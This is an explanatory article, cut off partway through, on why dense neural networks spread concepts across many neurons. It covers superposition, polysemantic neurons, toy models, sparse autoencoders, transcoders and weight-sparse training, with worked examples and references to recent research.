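# Why dense neural networks spread concepts across many connections, and what this means for explaining their behaviour

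## What a dense network is and how a concept can be spread through it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units and the adjustable connections between them. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far its output is from the desired one, and adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the error. In a dense network, almost every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. The large language models behind chatbots consist mostly of dense layers and have billions of connections. Engineers can read the strength of every connection, but none is labelled, and it is seldom obvious which of them represent a concept such as "French text" or "inside a quotation". Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why a network produces the output it does. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries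 to reverse engineer the network's computation.

Researchers disagree about how hard that is. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the AI company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main evidence for tangled neurons, and that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a part of a network and what counts as a concept, so the vocabulary matters more here than usual.

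### Units, weights and layers

A unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activation of each unit that feeds into it by the weight of the connection between them, then adds up the products and a constant (the bias). It then passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose a unit with a ReLU receives the activations 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0 through weights of 0.4, −0.6 and 0.3. The products add up to 0.7, so with a bias of zero the unit's activation is 0.7. With a bias of −1, the total would be −0.3 and the activation would be zero. Without the nonlinear function, any stack of layers could be replaced by multiplication by one matrix and the addition of a constant.

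Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. The units between the input and the output are called "hidden" units. As Smolensky pointed out in the 1980s in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, the training examples specify inputs and outputs but not what a hidden unit should compute. Researchers therefore have to find out after training what a hidden unit has come to represent.

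A layer is a set of units that the network computes together, and a matrix, or grid, of weights describes its connections to the previous layer. In a dense network, the matrix has a weight for every possible connection, so connecting 4,096 units to 4,096 others takes 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights. A network is weight-sparse if almost all its weights are zero. Each neuron in the experimental models of OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) has only a few dozen connections. At thirty connections per unit, the same layer would have about 123,000 nonzero weights, less than 1% of the dense layer's total, though sparse networks take more compute to train and run.

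### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the network keeps for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it and adds its result back. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

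Two kinds of layer alternate along the way. Attention layers move information between positions. Each consists of several heads that work in parallel, and a head copies information from the stream of one token into the stream of another, for example from an opening quotation mark to the place where the closing one belongs. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on each position separately. In the simplest form, a feed-forward layer computes

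MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the vector that the layer reads from the residual stream, W_in and W_out are weight matrices, b_in and b_out are biases, and σ is the nonlinear function, which acts on each number separately. The layer's hidden units are the numbers that come out of σ, and in what follows "neuron" always means one of these. Each neuron has a row of W_in, which determines what it responds to, and a column of W_out, which determines what it adds. The formula is therefore the same as a sum over neurons:

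MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ + b_out

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its column. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. The input can change how much of that vector the neuron adds, and whether it adds or subtracts it, but never the vector's direction.

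Many recent models use a gated version, SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two rows of input weights. The dot product of the input with one row passes through a smooth function similar to the ReLU to form a gate, which is then multiplied by the dot product with the other row. A gated neuron can take strongly negative values as well as positive ones, so its negative and positive values may play different roles.

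An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, the layer has 16,384 neurons and each of its two matrices has about 67 million weights. The imbalance grows with depth. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions a hundred to one, and the same number of neurons in later layers read from the stream.

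Rotating the stream's coordinates doesn't change the model's behaviour if every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream is adjusted to match, so there is no particular reason to expect the stream's 17th coordinate to mean anything. Neurons can't be rotated in this way, because σ acts on each of them individually. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls coordinates like these a privileged basis. It makes sense to ask what a single unit stands for only in a privileged basis, and even there the unit may not stand for a single concept.

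### Three senses of "spread"

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this is a car" or "this text is French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons whose activity rises together when the property is present. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah objected to calling any function of the input a feature, because "car or cat" would then count as a feature just as "car" does. Olah preferred to define features as the independent units that make up a representation, but conceded that this definition is vaguer.

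When people say that a dense network spreads its concepts, they may mean that several neurons represent one concept, that one neuron helps represent several concepts, or that one computation runs over several layers. The table gives an invented example of how the first two occur together. Each row shows the activations of three neurons when only one concept is present.

| Concept in the input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
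|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Car | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Piano | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Each row has two nonzero entries, so each concept occupies two neurons. Each column also has two, so each neuron serves two concepts. Someone who sees only an activation of 0.8 in neuron A cannot tell a cat from a car, but can do so by also checking neuron B. If a cat and a car appear together and their effects add, the activations are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Anyone with the table can still calculate how much of each concept is present by solving three equations in three unknowns. With a fourth concept, the equations no longer have a unique solution. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It makes the activations much harder to interpret, but concepts can be spread across neurons without it.

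A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons as widespread in language models. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The introductory site AISafety.info gives the usual argument that the neuron really does respond to unrelated things. If it detected something that cats and cars share, such as sleekness, snakes and ferrets should activate it too, and in experiments on neurons of this kind they did not. Cammarata now holds that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. The argument from snakes and ferrets rules out sleekness but not the V shape, because it tests only the shared properties that somebody has thought of.

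Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret. AISafety.info gives the example of two neurons that carry five features each and are connected by a single weight. That weight governs 25 possible connections between features, and its value alone isn't enough to determine which of them the network uses.

A neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is harder to classify. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that it pushes the model towards the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron serves two concepts if judged by what activates it, but has one function if judged by what it adds to the output. A good deal of the recent disagreement comes from some people judging neurons by what activates them and others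 by their effect on the output.

A behaviour can also be spread over several layers. OpenAI's sparse models have to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In one of them, a neuron in layer 0 detects that a quotation mark is present, and another in the same layer distinguishes single from double. An attention head in layer 10 then copies the type to the end of the string. Each part is easy to describe, but no single layer contains the whole behaviour, and a researcher who studied only layer 10 would see the type being copied without seeing where that information came from. The different kinds of spread can therefore occur separately. Shone and Dunlap reported something similar for facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

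### Local and distributed representation

The distinction between local and distributed schemes predates language models. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter in Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), called a scheme local if each entity has its own unit, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many entities. Hinton and his colleagues favoured distributed schemes because they help a network generalise. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same changes to the weights also raise its estimate that gorillas like onions. In a local scheme, learning about chimpanzees would not affect what the network stores about gorillas. They accepted that in a distributed scheme each connection helps to store many patterns, so no memory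 can be traced to a single place. Smolensky later described what classical programs express with one symbol as many smaller constituents working together.

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of distributed code, one much easier to interpret than the other. With four colours and four shapes, a local code, which is not distributed, needs sixteen neurons, one for each coloured shape. A compositional code is distributed and needs eight, one per colour and one per shape, so a green square activates two of them. The second kind of distributed code uses only four neurons and gives each coloured shape an arbitrary on-off pattern, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. A reader can understand the compositional code from eight short descriptions. No neuron in the four-neuron code means anything by itself, so the reader needs the complete list of sixteen patterns.

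### Explaining a behaviour part by part

Sixteen patterns are few enough to list, but a hundred on-off properties have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, and no one can check a network's behaviour on each. Olah compared the problem to that of a programmer who has a compiled program and no source code. The programmer divides the memory into variables, works out what each one holds, and then reads the instructions that act on them, rather than testing every possible state of the memory. A network's activations correspond to the memory and its weights to the instructions, and a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the activations at both of its ends represent. A hundred descriptions can replace the list of combinations if the activations divide into a hundred parts that each keep their meaning whatever the others are doing. The saving shrinks or disappears if a part's meaning changes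 with its neighbours. Hinton and colleagues had already warned that if a network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interactions, even someone who sets every connection by hand may only seem to understand that behaviour.

A circuit is a set of units and connections that together carry out one behaviour. Researchers usually look for circuits by ablation, which means switching a unit off, or fixing it at its average value, and seeing what changes. The quotation-mark circuit still did its task when OpenAI removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when OpenAI deleted only the circuit's few connections. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied ablation across a whole network, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks that are themselves dense. Removing the weakest 92.2% of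 neuron activations on each pass raised the model's error at predicting text by only 2.9%. So most neurons matter little at any given moment, but this doesn't show that most are dispensable, since a different set may be strong at the next token. If removing a single neuron changes nothing, the neuron may have done nothing, or others may carry the same information and compensate for its loss.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the full network computes. This is a stricter requirement than plausibility. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The study found "significant" responses to human emotion because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. Similarly, several popular interpretability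 methods, including ablation-style causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence unless the same method finds no such explanation for a network that has learned nothing.

### Four views of the tangle

Researchers have proposed describing different parts of a network. On the superposition view, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, so researchers must first translate its activations into a longer list of features, usually with a second trained network. Supporters of the sparse-wiring view prefer to avoid this overlap by training networks in which most weights are zero from the start. Supporters of the weight-decomposition view look for a network's natural parts among its weights, in groups that may span several layers, and treat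 neither neurons nor directions of activation as basic. On the readable-neuron view, most neurons in ordinary dense networks already have one main job, and researchers can study them as they are.

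## The superposition view: more concepts than neurons

A layer of a language model may have sixteen thousand neurons, but the text it processes refers to far more than sixteen thousand things, almost all of them absent from any one sentence. On the superposition view, this is why neurons are shared between concepts. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues argued that overlapping directions cause little confusion as long as few features are present at once. Their example of rare features was people like themselves, who have only a modest public presence. Language models have information about such people, though their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for one such person would be inactive nearly all the time, but a dense layer computes every neuron for every token, so it would take as much computation as a neuron in constant use.

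By the same reasoning, mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because the sub-networks that a token skips use no compute. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no direct test of that prediction.

### A small network with known features

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can simply count them and compare the total with the number of neurons. Elhage and colleagues got round this by inventing the features. In their toy model, each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually zero, and when it is present it takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter vector h of m numbers, then tries to recover the original list:

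h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a bias and applies the ReLU. Another feature j adds a false signal of size wᵢ·wⱼ, called interference, to this readout unless wᵢ and wⱼ are at right angles.

Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

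L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

The weights reflect that some features matter more than others for a real network's task. One experiment used twenty features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. A model without the ReLU kept the five most important features and discarded the other fifteen, however rare the features were. The model with the ReLU did the same when all the features were always present, but as they became rarer, it began to represent more than five. The less important features started sharing dimensions first, often in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and the most important ones did so last.

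In the opposite pair, two features share one dimension, with h = x₁ − x₂, so a positive h means feature 1 and a negative h means feature 2. Errors occur only when both features are present and cancel out. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Shi and colleagues calculated that storing one feature and always reading the other as zero gives an expected squared error of p, while the opposite pair gives 2p². Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, the errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. The ReLU is essential to this, because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

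A related model shows which features end up sharing. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis and colleagues, 2022) defines the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of ½, and the capacities add up to at most m. In this model, the most important features each get a whole dimension and the least important get none. Those in between share dimensions, but only if their values have a kurtosis above 3, meaning they are usually near zero but occasionally far from it. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing can be worthwhile once p falls below one third. This threshold differs from the one half above because the two models measure error differently, but in both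 models sharing becomes worthwhile when features are rare enough.

### Five features in two dimensions

When Elhage and colleagues trained the model to store five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, in two dimensions, the five directions formed a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. The table shows what happens if each direction has length 1, each feature has the value 1 when present, and the bias is −0.309, which cancels the overlap between neighbours (cos 72° = 0.309).

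| Feature | Angle | Dot product, feature 1 alone | Output | Dot product, features 1 and 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.309 | 0 | 0.618 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.809 | 0 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.809 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.309 | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the network identifies it correctly, but the bias makes its value too small. Trained networks correct for this by lengthening the vectors. If each vector is about 20% longer and the bias is −0.447, the output is exactly 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

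When features 1 and 3 are both present, their directions add up to a vector at 72 degrees, the direction of feature 2. The network's output therefore indicates feature 2, which is absent, instead of the two features that are present. A better readout could not distinguish these cases, because feature 2 alone with a value of 0.618 produces the same h.

Neighbouring pairs don't have this problem. When features 1 and 2 are both present, each has a dot product of 1.309 and an output of 1. So only the five non-neighbouring pairs, out of ten possible pairs, clash. If each feature is present with probability 0.05, independently of the others, a clashing pair is present without any other feature on 5 × 0.05² × 0.95³ of inputs, or about 1.1%. At a probability of 0.01, the figure is about 0.05%. Inputs with three or more features add only about 0.1%, even at a probability of 0.05.

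The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and ignore the other three. That network would miss at least one feature on 14.3% of inputs if each feature had a 0.05 probability of appearing, and on 3.0% if the probability were 0.01. Making the features five times rarer therefore reduces omissions about fivefold but clashes about twenty-twofold, because a clash requires two rare features to appear at once.

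Real features don't occur independently, but this need not make interference worse. In further experiments by Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to appear together ended up at right angles where there was room, while features that never appeared together tended to end up in opposite directions. Interference is then mostly between features that seldom occur together.

### Why more dimensions leave more room

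Two dimensions leave little room, so any two directions in a pentagon overlap by at least 0.309. The dot product of two random unit vectors in m dimensions is a sum of m small positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel and leave a total of around 1/√m. With 4,096 dimensions that is about 0.016, or an angle of about 89 degrees. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular, within any fixed tolerance, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

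Small overlaps add up. If a hundred features are present and their interference is as often positive as negative, the total error in a readout is around √100 × 0.016, or 0.16, which a modest bias can remove. If all the errors had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, more than the signal. The number of features present at once is therefore limited much more tightly than the number stored. According to Shi and colleagues, a fixed linear readout that works for every combination of k features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation needs only about k·log(d/k) dimensions, where d is the total number of features. Ignoring constant factors, for a hundred features out of a million, the linear readout needs about 10,000 dimensions and the decoder roughly 900. A transformer layer can't run such a search,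 so a researcher's decoder might recover features that the network's next layer can't use.

Real language models provide some evidence as well. The average squared overlap between random directions is 1/m, where m is the model's width, so if interference causes most of a model's error, doubling the width should roughly halve that error. In 2025 Yizhou Liu and colleagues fitted this relation to openly available language models and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. As Shi and colleagues point out, Liu's team analysed the final matrix, which scores the possible next tokens, and counted each token as a feature. The result is encouraging for the theory but provides little evidence about the neurons in the middle of a model.

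### From storage to computation

The compressed vector in the toy model resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 hidden neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. Each neuron served a single feature when features were common, but when features were rare enough, neurons served several and the network computed more than 20 absolute values.

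Between these extremes, the same network contained both kinds of neuron. Many of the shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mixture. Elhage and colleagues noted that neurons in language models often show the same pattern. Someone who looks only at the examples that activate such a neuron most strongly could therefore mistake it for a single-purpose neuron.

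Computing with overlapping features is harder than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of "both A and B are present" features. If depth and numerical precision are fixed, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m of these features, which is still far more than one per neuron but far fewer than the exponentially many it can store.

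It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and the network did better than one that computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. The following year Bhagat and colleagues found that the set-up had unintentionally mixed the features slightly in the target output, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the others. When they raised the error to the fourth power, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network learned to use each neuron for several features. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron handled ten to twelve features. So for this task, rare features and a shortage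 of neurons were not enough to make the network compute in superposition, and whether it did so depended on the choice of loss.

### Shared neurons without a shortage

Neurons can also respond to several concepts when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't directly reward keeping a concept in one neuron. Suppose two neurons represent feature A as (0.71, 0.71) and feature B as (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis.

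*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes polysemantic neurons in general to this freedom to choose coordinates. Its examples come from a 2024 study by Dreyer and colleagues of the image classifier ResNet50. One neuron responds to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The argument is convincing for the residual stream but weaker for neurons, whose coordinates are not free to rotate. Even so, some computations call for mixed neurons. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, which needs neurons that respond to x + y and x − y. Someone who tested those neurons with x and y separately would call them polysemantic, although the network has only two quantities to represent.

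Neurons can also become polysemantic by chance. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen even when there are plenty of neurons for every feature, and calls it incidental polysemanticity. The paper's toy network has a penalty on its total activation, which gradually concentrates each feature in a single neuron, usually the one with the largest random initial weight for that feature. With m neurons, two features have a 1/m chance of both having their largest initial weight on the same neuron. In half of those cases the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and training removes one of them from that neuron. In the other half, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other makes it negative, so the output can distinguish them and training leaves both in place.

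With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/4m. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, that is four, even though there are sixteen neurons for every feature. But the training inputs contained only one feature at a time, so sharing never caused an error. If two features that shared a neuron had often appeared together, they would have cancelled out, and training would probably have separated them.

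Starting conditions also affect how many neurons respond to a single feature. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that toy networks with a negative starting bias ended up with more of these neurons without increasing the loss, even when the networks had fewer neurons than features.

A polysemantic neuron is therefore not proof of superposition. Under the definition Shi and colleagues adopt, the features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Showing that a layer represents more features than it has neurons also requires counting the recoverable features and finding more than m. The strongest evidence from trained language models does not meet this standard. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues found early-layer neurons that each respond to many unrelated word sequences but together identify a particular compound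 word. Summing the activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from the other word combinations observed. They took this as evidence of superposition but did not try to show that features outnumbered neurons.

It is also hard to decide what counts as an unrelated concept. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that detects the word "bank" responds to both rivers and finance, so a measure that counts meanings will score it as polysemantic. Cammarata raises a similar doubt about the early vision neurons. Measures can also miss polysemanticity, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the inputs that most activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those that most activate a real neuron. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has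 measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from a shortage of neurons rather than other causes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Compressed sensing can recover sparse features from a layer's activations even when the features outnumber the layer's dimensions, but it assumes the feature directions are known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for neural networks, so the directions must also be learned from the activations.

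Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) make the theoretical case for doing this in three steps in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. First, networks trained to classify recover the underlying features of their data, but mixed together linearly. Second, sparse coding can undo the mixing. Third, tests based on behavioural tasks can check whether people recognise the results as concepts. The link between the first two steps is weak because, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem behind the first assumes as many dimensions as features, which rules out superposition.

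In practice, the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations h of the first:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The list z is much longer than h, and its entries are called latents. Column i of D is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction ĥ, and it is a candidate for the direction of a real feature. The first term of the loss rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity so that only a few latents are active on each token, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of D have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the latents tiny and the columns huge. The penalty still makes the active latents smaller than they should be. Many newer designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest latents and setting the others to zero.

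After training, researchers label a latent by reading the text that activates it. They can also raise or lower the latent to see how the model's output changes. Among the largest dictionaries, Shi and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary before training, so these figures are not counts of the models' features.

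### Transcoders and features that last for several layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how a layer turns one set of features into another. Between two sets of latents there is usually an MLP layer, and because its neurons are nonlinear, the effect of one latent on another depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder deals with this by imitating the layer itself. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the layer's input x and tries to produce the layer's output:

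z = ReLU(Ux + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

loss = |MLP(x) − ŷ|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The connection between latents in different layers is then easy to calculate. If we ignore attention and the normalisation between layers, latent i in an earlier layer adds zᵢ(uⱼ·dᵢ) to the input of latent j in a later one, where zᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is the direction it writes to, and uⱼ is the direction latent j reads from. The factor uⱼ·dᵢ is the same for every input, but it may be nonzero only because the two directions overlap by chance.

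A feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers may show up as ten nearly identical latents in ten separate transcoders. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer l is a sum over all the layers up to that point:

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = Σₖ≤ₗ D⁽ᵏ→ˡ⁾ z⁽ᵏ⁾ + c⁽ˡ⁾

One latent can then replace the ten copies, which makes diagrams of the model's computation much smaller. However, a latent in layer 3 may directly affect layer 12 even when the original model computed that effect gradually across the layers between. Transcoders also leave part of each layer's output unexplained, and researchers who trace computations through them usually include this remainder in the diagram as a separate error term.

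### How much the dictionaries recover

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a dictionary has found the right features. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues tested this in 2026 using invented data with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and trained dictionaries of 3,200 latents. When all the features were equally common, two popular designs explained about 67% of the variance but came close to only three of the 3,200 directions. When some features were much more common than others, the same designs explained 71% of the variance and found 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them belonging to the most common features. By contrast, a design that kept only the k largest latents recovered 99.9% of the directions when all the features were equally common. In a real language model, however, the true features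 are unknown, so researchers cannot check in this way which design has found them.

The part of an activation that a dictionary misses may also matter more than its size suggests. In another 2026 experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for various concepts into two parts, one of which held only 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this small part with that of another concept put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the larger part did so in 5%. This shows that a reconstruction could capture 90% of the variance and still lose most of what affects behaviour, although the experiment did not test sparse autoencoders directly.

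Dictionaries also tend to divide concepts in ways that reduce the penalty. In feature splitting, a latent for a general concept may break up into several narrower ones. In absorption, a specific latent represents part of what a general one should. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Both should be active on "snake", but the penalty is lower if the snake latent includes the first letter in its own direction, because the general latent can then stay off. The general latent then looks like a reliable detector of words that begin with S but fails on "snake", and its label doesn't indicate the exception.

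Larger dictionaries don't solve this. In a 2025 benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, increasing the dictionary from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design but made absorption worse for all except one. The exception, a "Matryoshka" design, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. In tests by Bussmann and colleagues on Google's Gemma-2-2B, this design reduced a measure of absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 but explained two percentage points less of the variance. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that splitting, and the opposite fault of merging several features into one latent, arise whenever features often occur together. The features need not be correlated, since two very common features will often coincide by chance. The problem affects small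 dictionaries as well as large ones.

Some of the usual measures of success barely depend on the directions a dictionary has learned. Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on real activations with some of the directions frozen at or near random values. According to Shi and colleagues, these scored 0.87 for how accurately written descriptions predicted their latents, against 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts. Other tests do show a clear benefit from training. On a grammatical task in GPT-2 small, where Makelov and colleagues already knew which features the model used, dictionaries with frozen random directions were much worse at controlling the model's answers. Dictionaries trained on a chess-playing transformer allowed researchers to reconstruct the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on an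 untrained transformer. Sparse autoencoders evidently do find structure that a network has learned. However, simple linear probes, trained with labels for each property of the board, scored 0.98.

Shi and colleagues describe two studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders also compared poorly with simple methods. Wu and colleagues found that they were not competitive with prompting, fine-tuning and other simple methods at steering a model or detecting a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues used latents to classify text when data were scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, and in each case ordinary logistic regression on the activations did better on average. Anyone who already knows which concept to look for, and has labelled examples of it, will usually do better with a probe. The main reason to train a dictionary is that it needs no labels and may find a concept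 that nobody thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is least likely to find the features for rare concepts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a dictionary of 13 million features that included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. On that basis, Olah estimated that the model had at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary contained. If the toy models are a good guide, a network can pack these rare features most tightly. A sparse autoencoder also has the fewest examples of them to learn from.

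## The sparse-wiring view: train networks with few connections

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders try to translate a trained network's activations, whereas supporters of sparse wiring change how the network is trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the OpenAI paper that described the quotation-mark circuit, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues argued that a network is less likely to spread a concept over many units if each unit has only a few connections.

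The earlier example of cats, cars and pianos shows why. Each concept activates two of the three neurons A, B and C. A neuron in the next layer that should respond only to cats has to compute about 0.54A + 0.95B − 0.71C, which takes three connections. If cats had their own neuron, one would be enough. In a dense network, the two extra connections are available anyway. When the number of nonzero weights is small and fixed, using two more for cats leaves fewer for everything else. Giving each concept its own neuron takes more neurons, so Gao and colleagues made their networks wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant.

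A weight of zero also guarantees that one unit does not directly affect another, which rules out chance connections like those between transcoder latents. According to the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, this guarantee is the main advantage of sparse weights, though such models are very expensive to train.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activity instead of connections. They kept the weights dense but allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Written descriptions of these neurons predicted whether they would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

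### Training with most weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. Most had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. At each training step, the optimiser adjusted the weights in the usual way. The program then kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero, so that every matrix had the same fraction of nonzero weights.

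Suppose four weights are 0.50, −0.02, 0 and 0, and the program can keep only two. The optimiser changes them to 0.49, −0.01, 0.03 and 0. The program keeps 0.49 and 0.03, so the third connection replaces the second. This can happen because the optimiser still calculates gradients for weights that are zero.

The network starts out dense. The permitted fraction of nonzero weights then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. By the end, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. The program leaves each neuron at least four nonzero weights to reduce the chance that the neuron stops working altogether. A separate table of how often each token follows each other token is dense, so the sparse weights do not have to store these frequencies.

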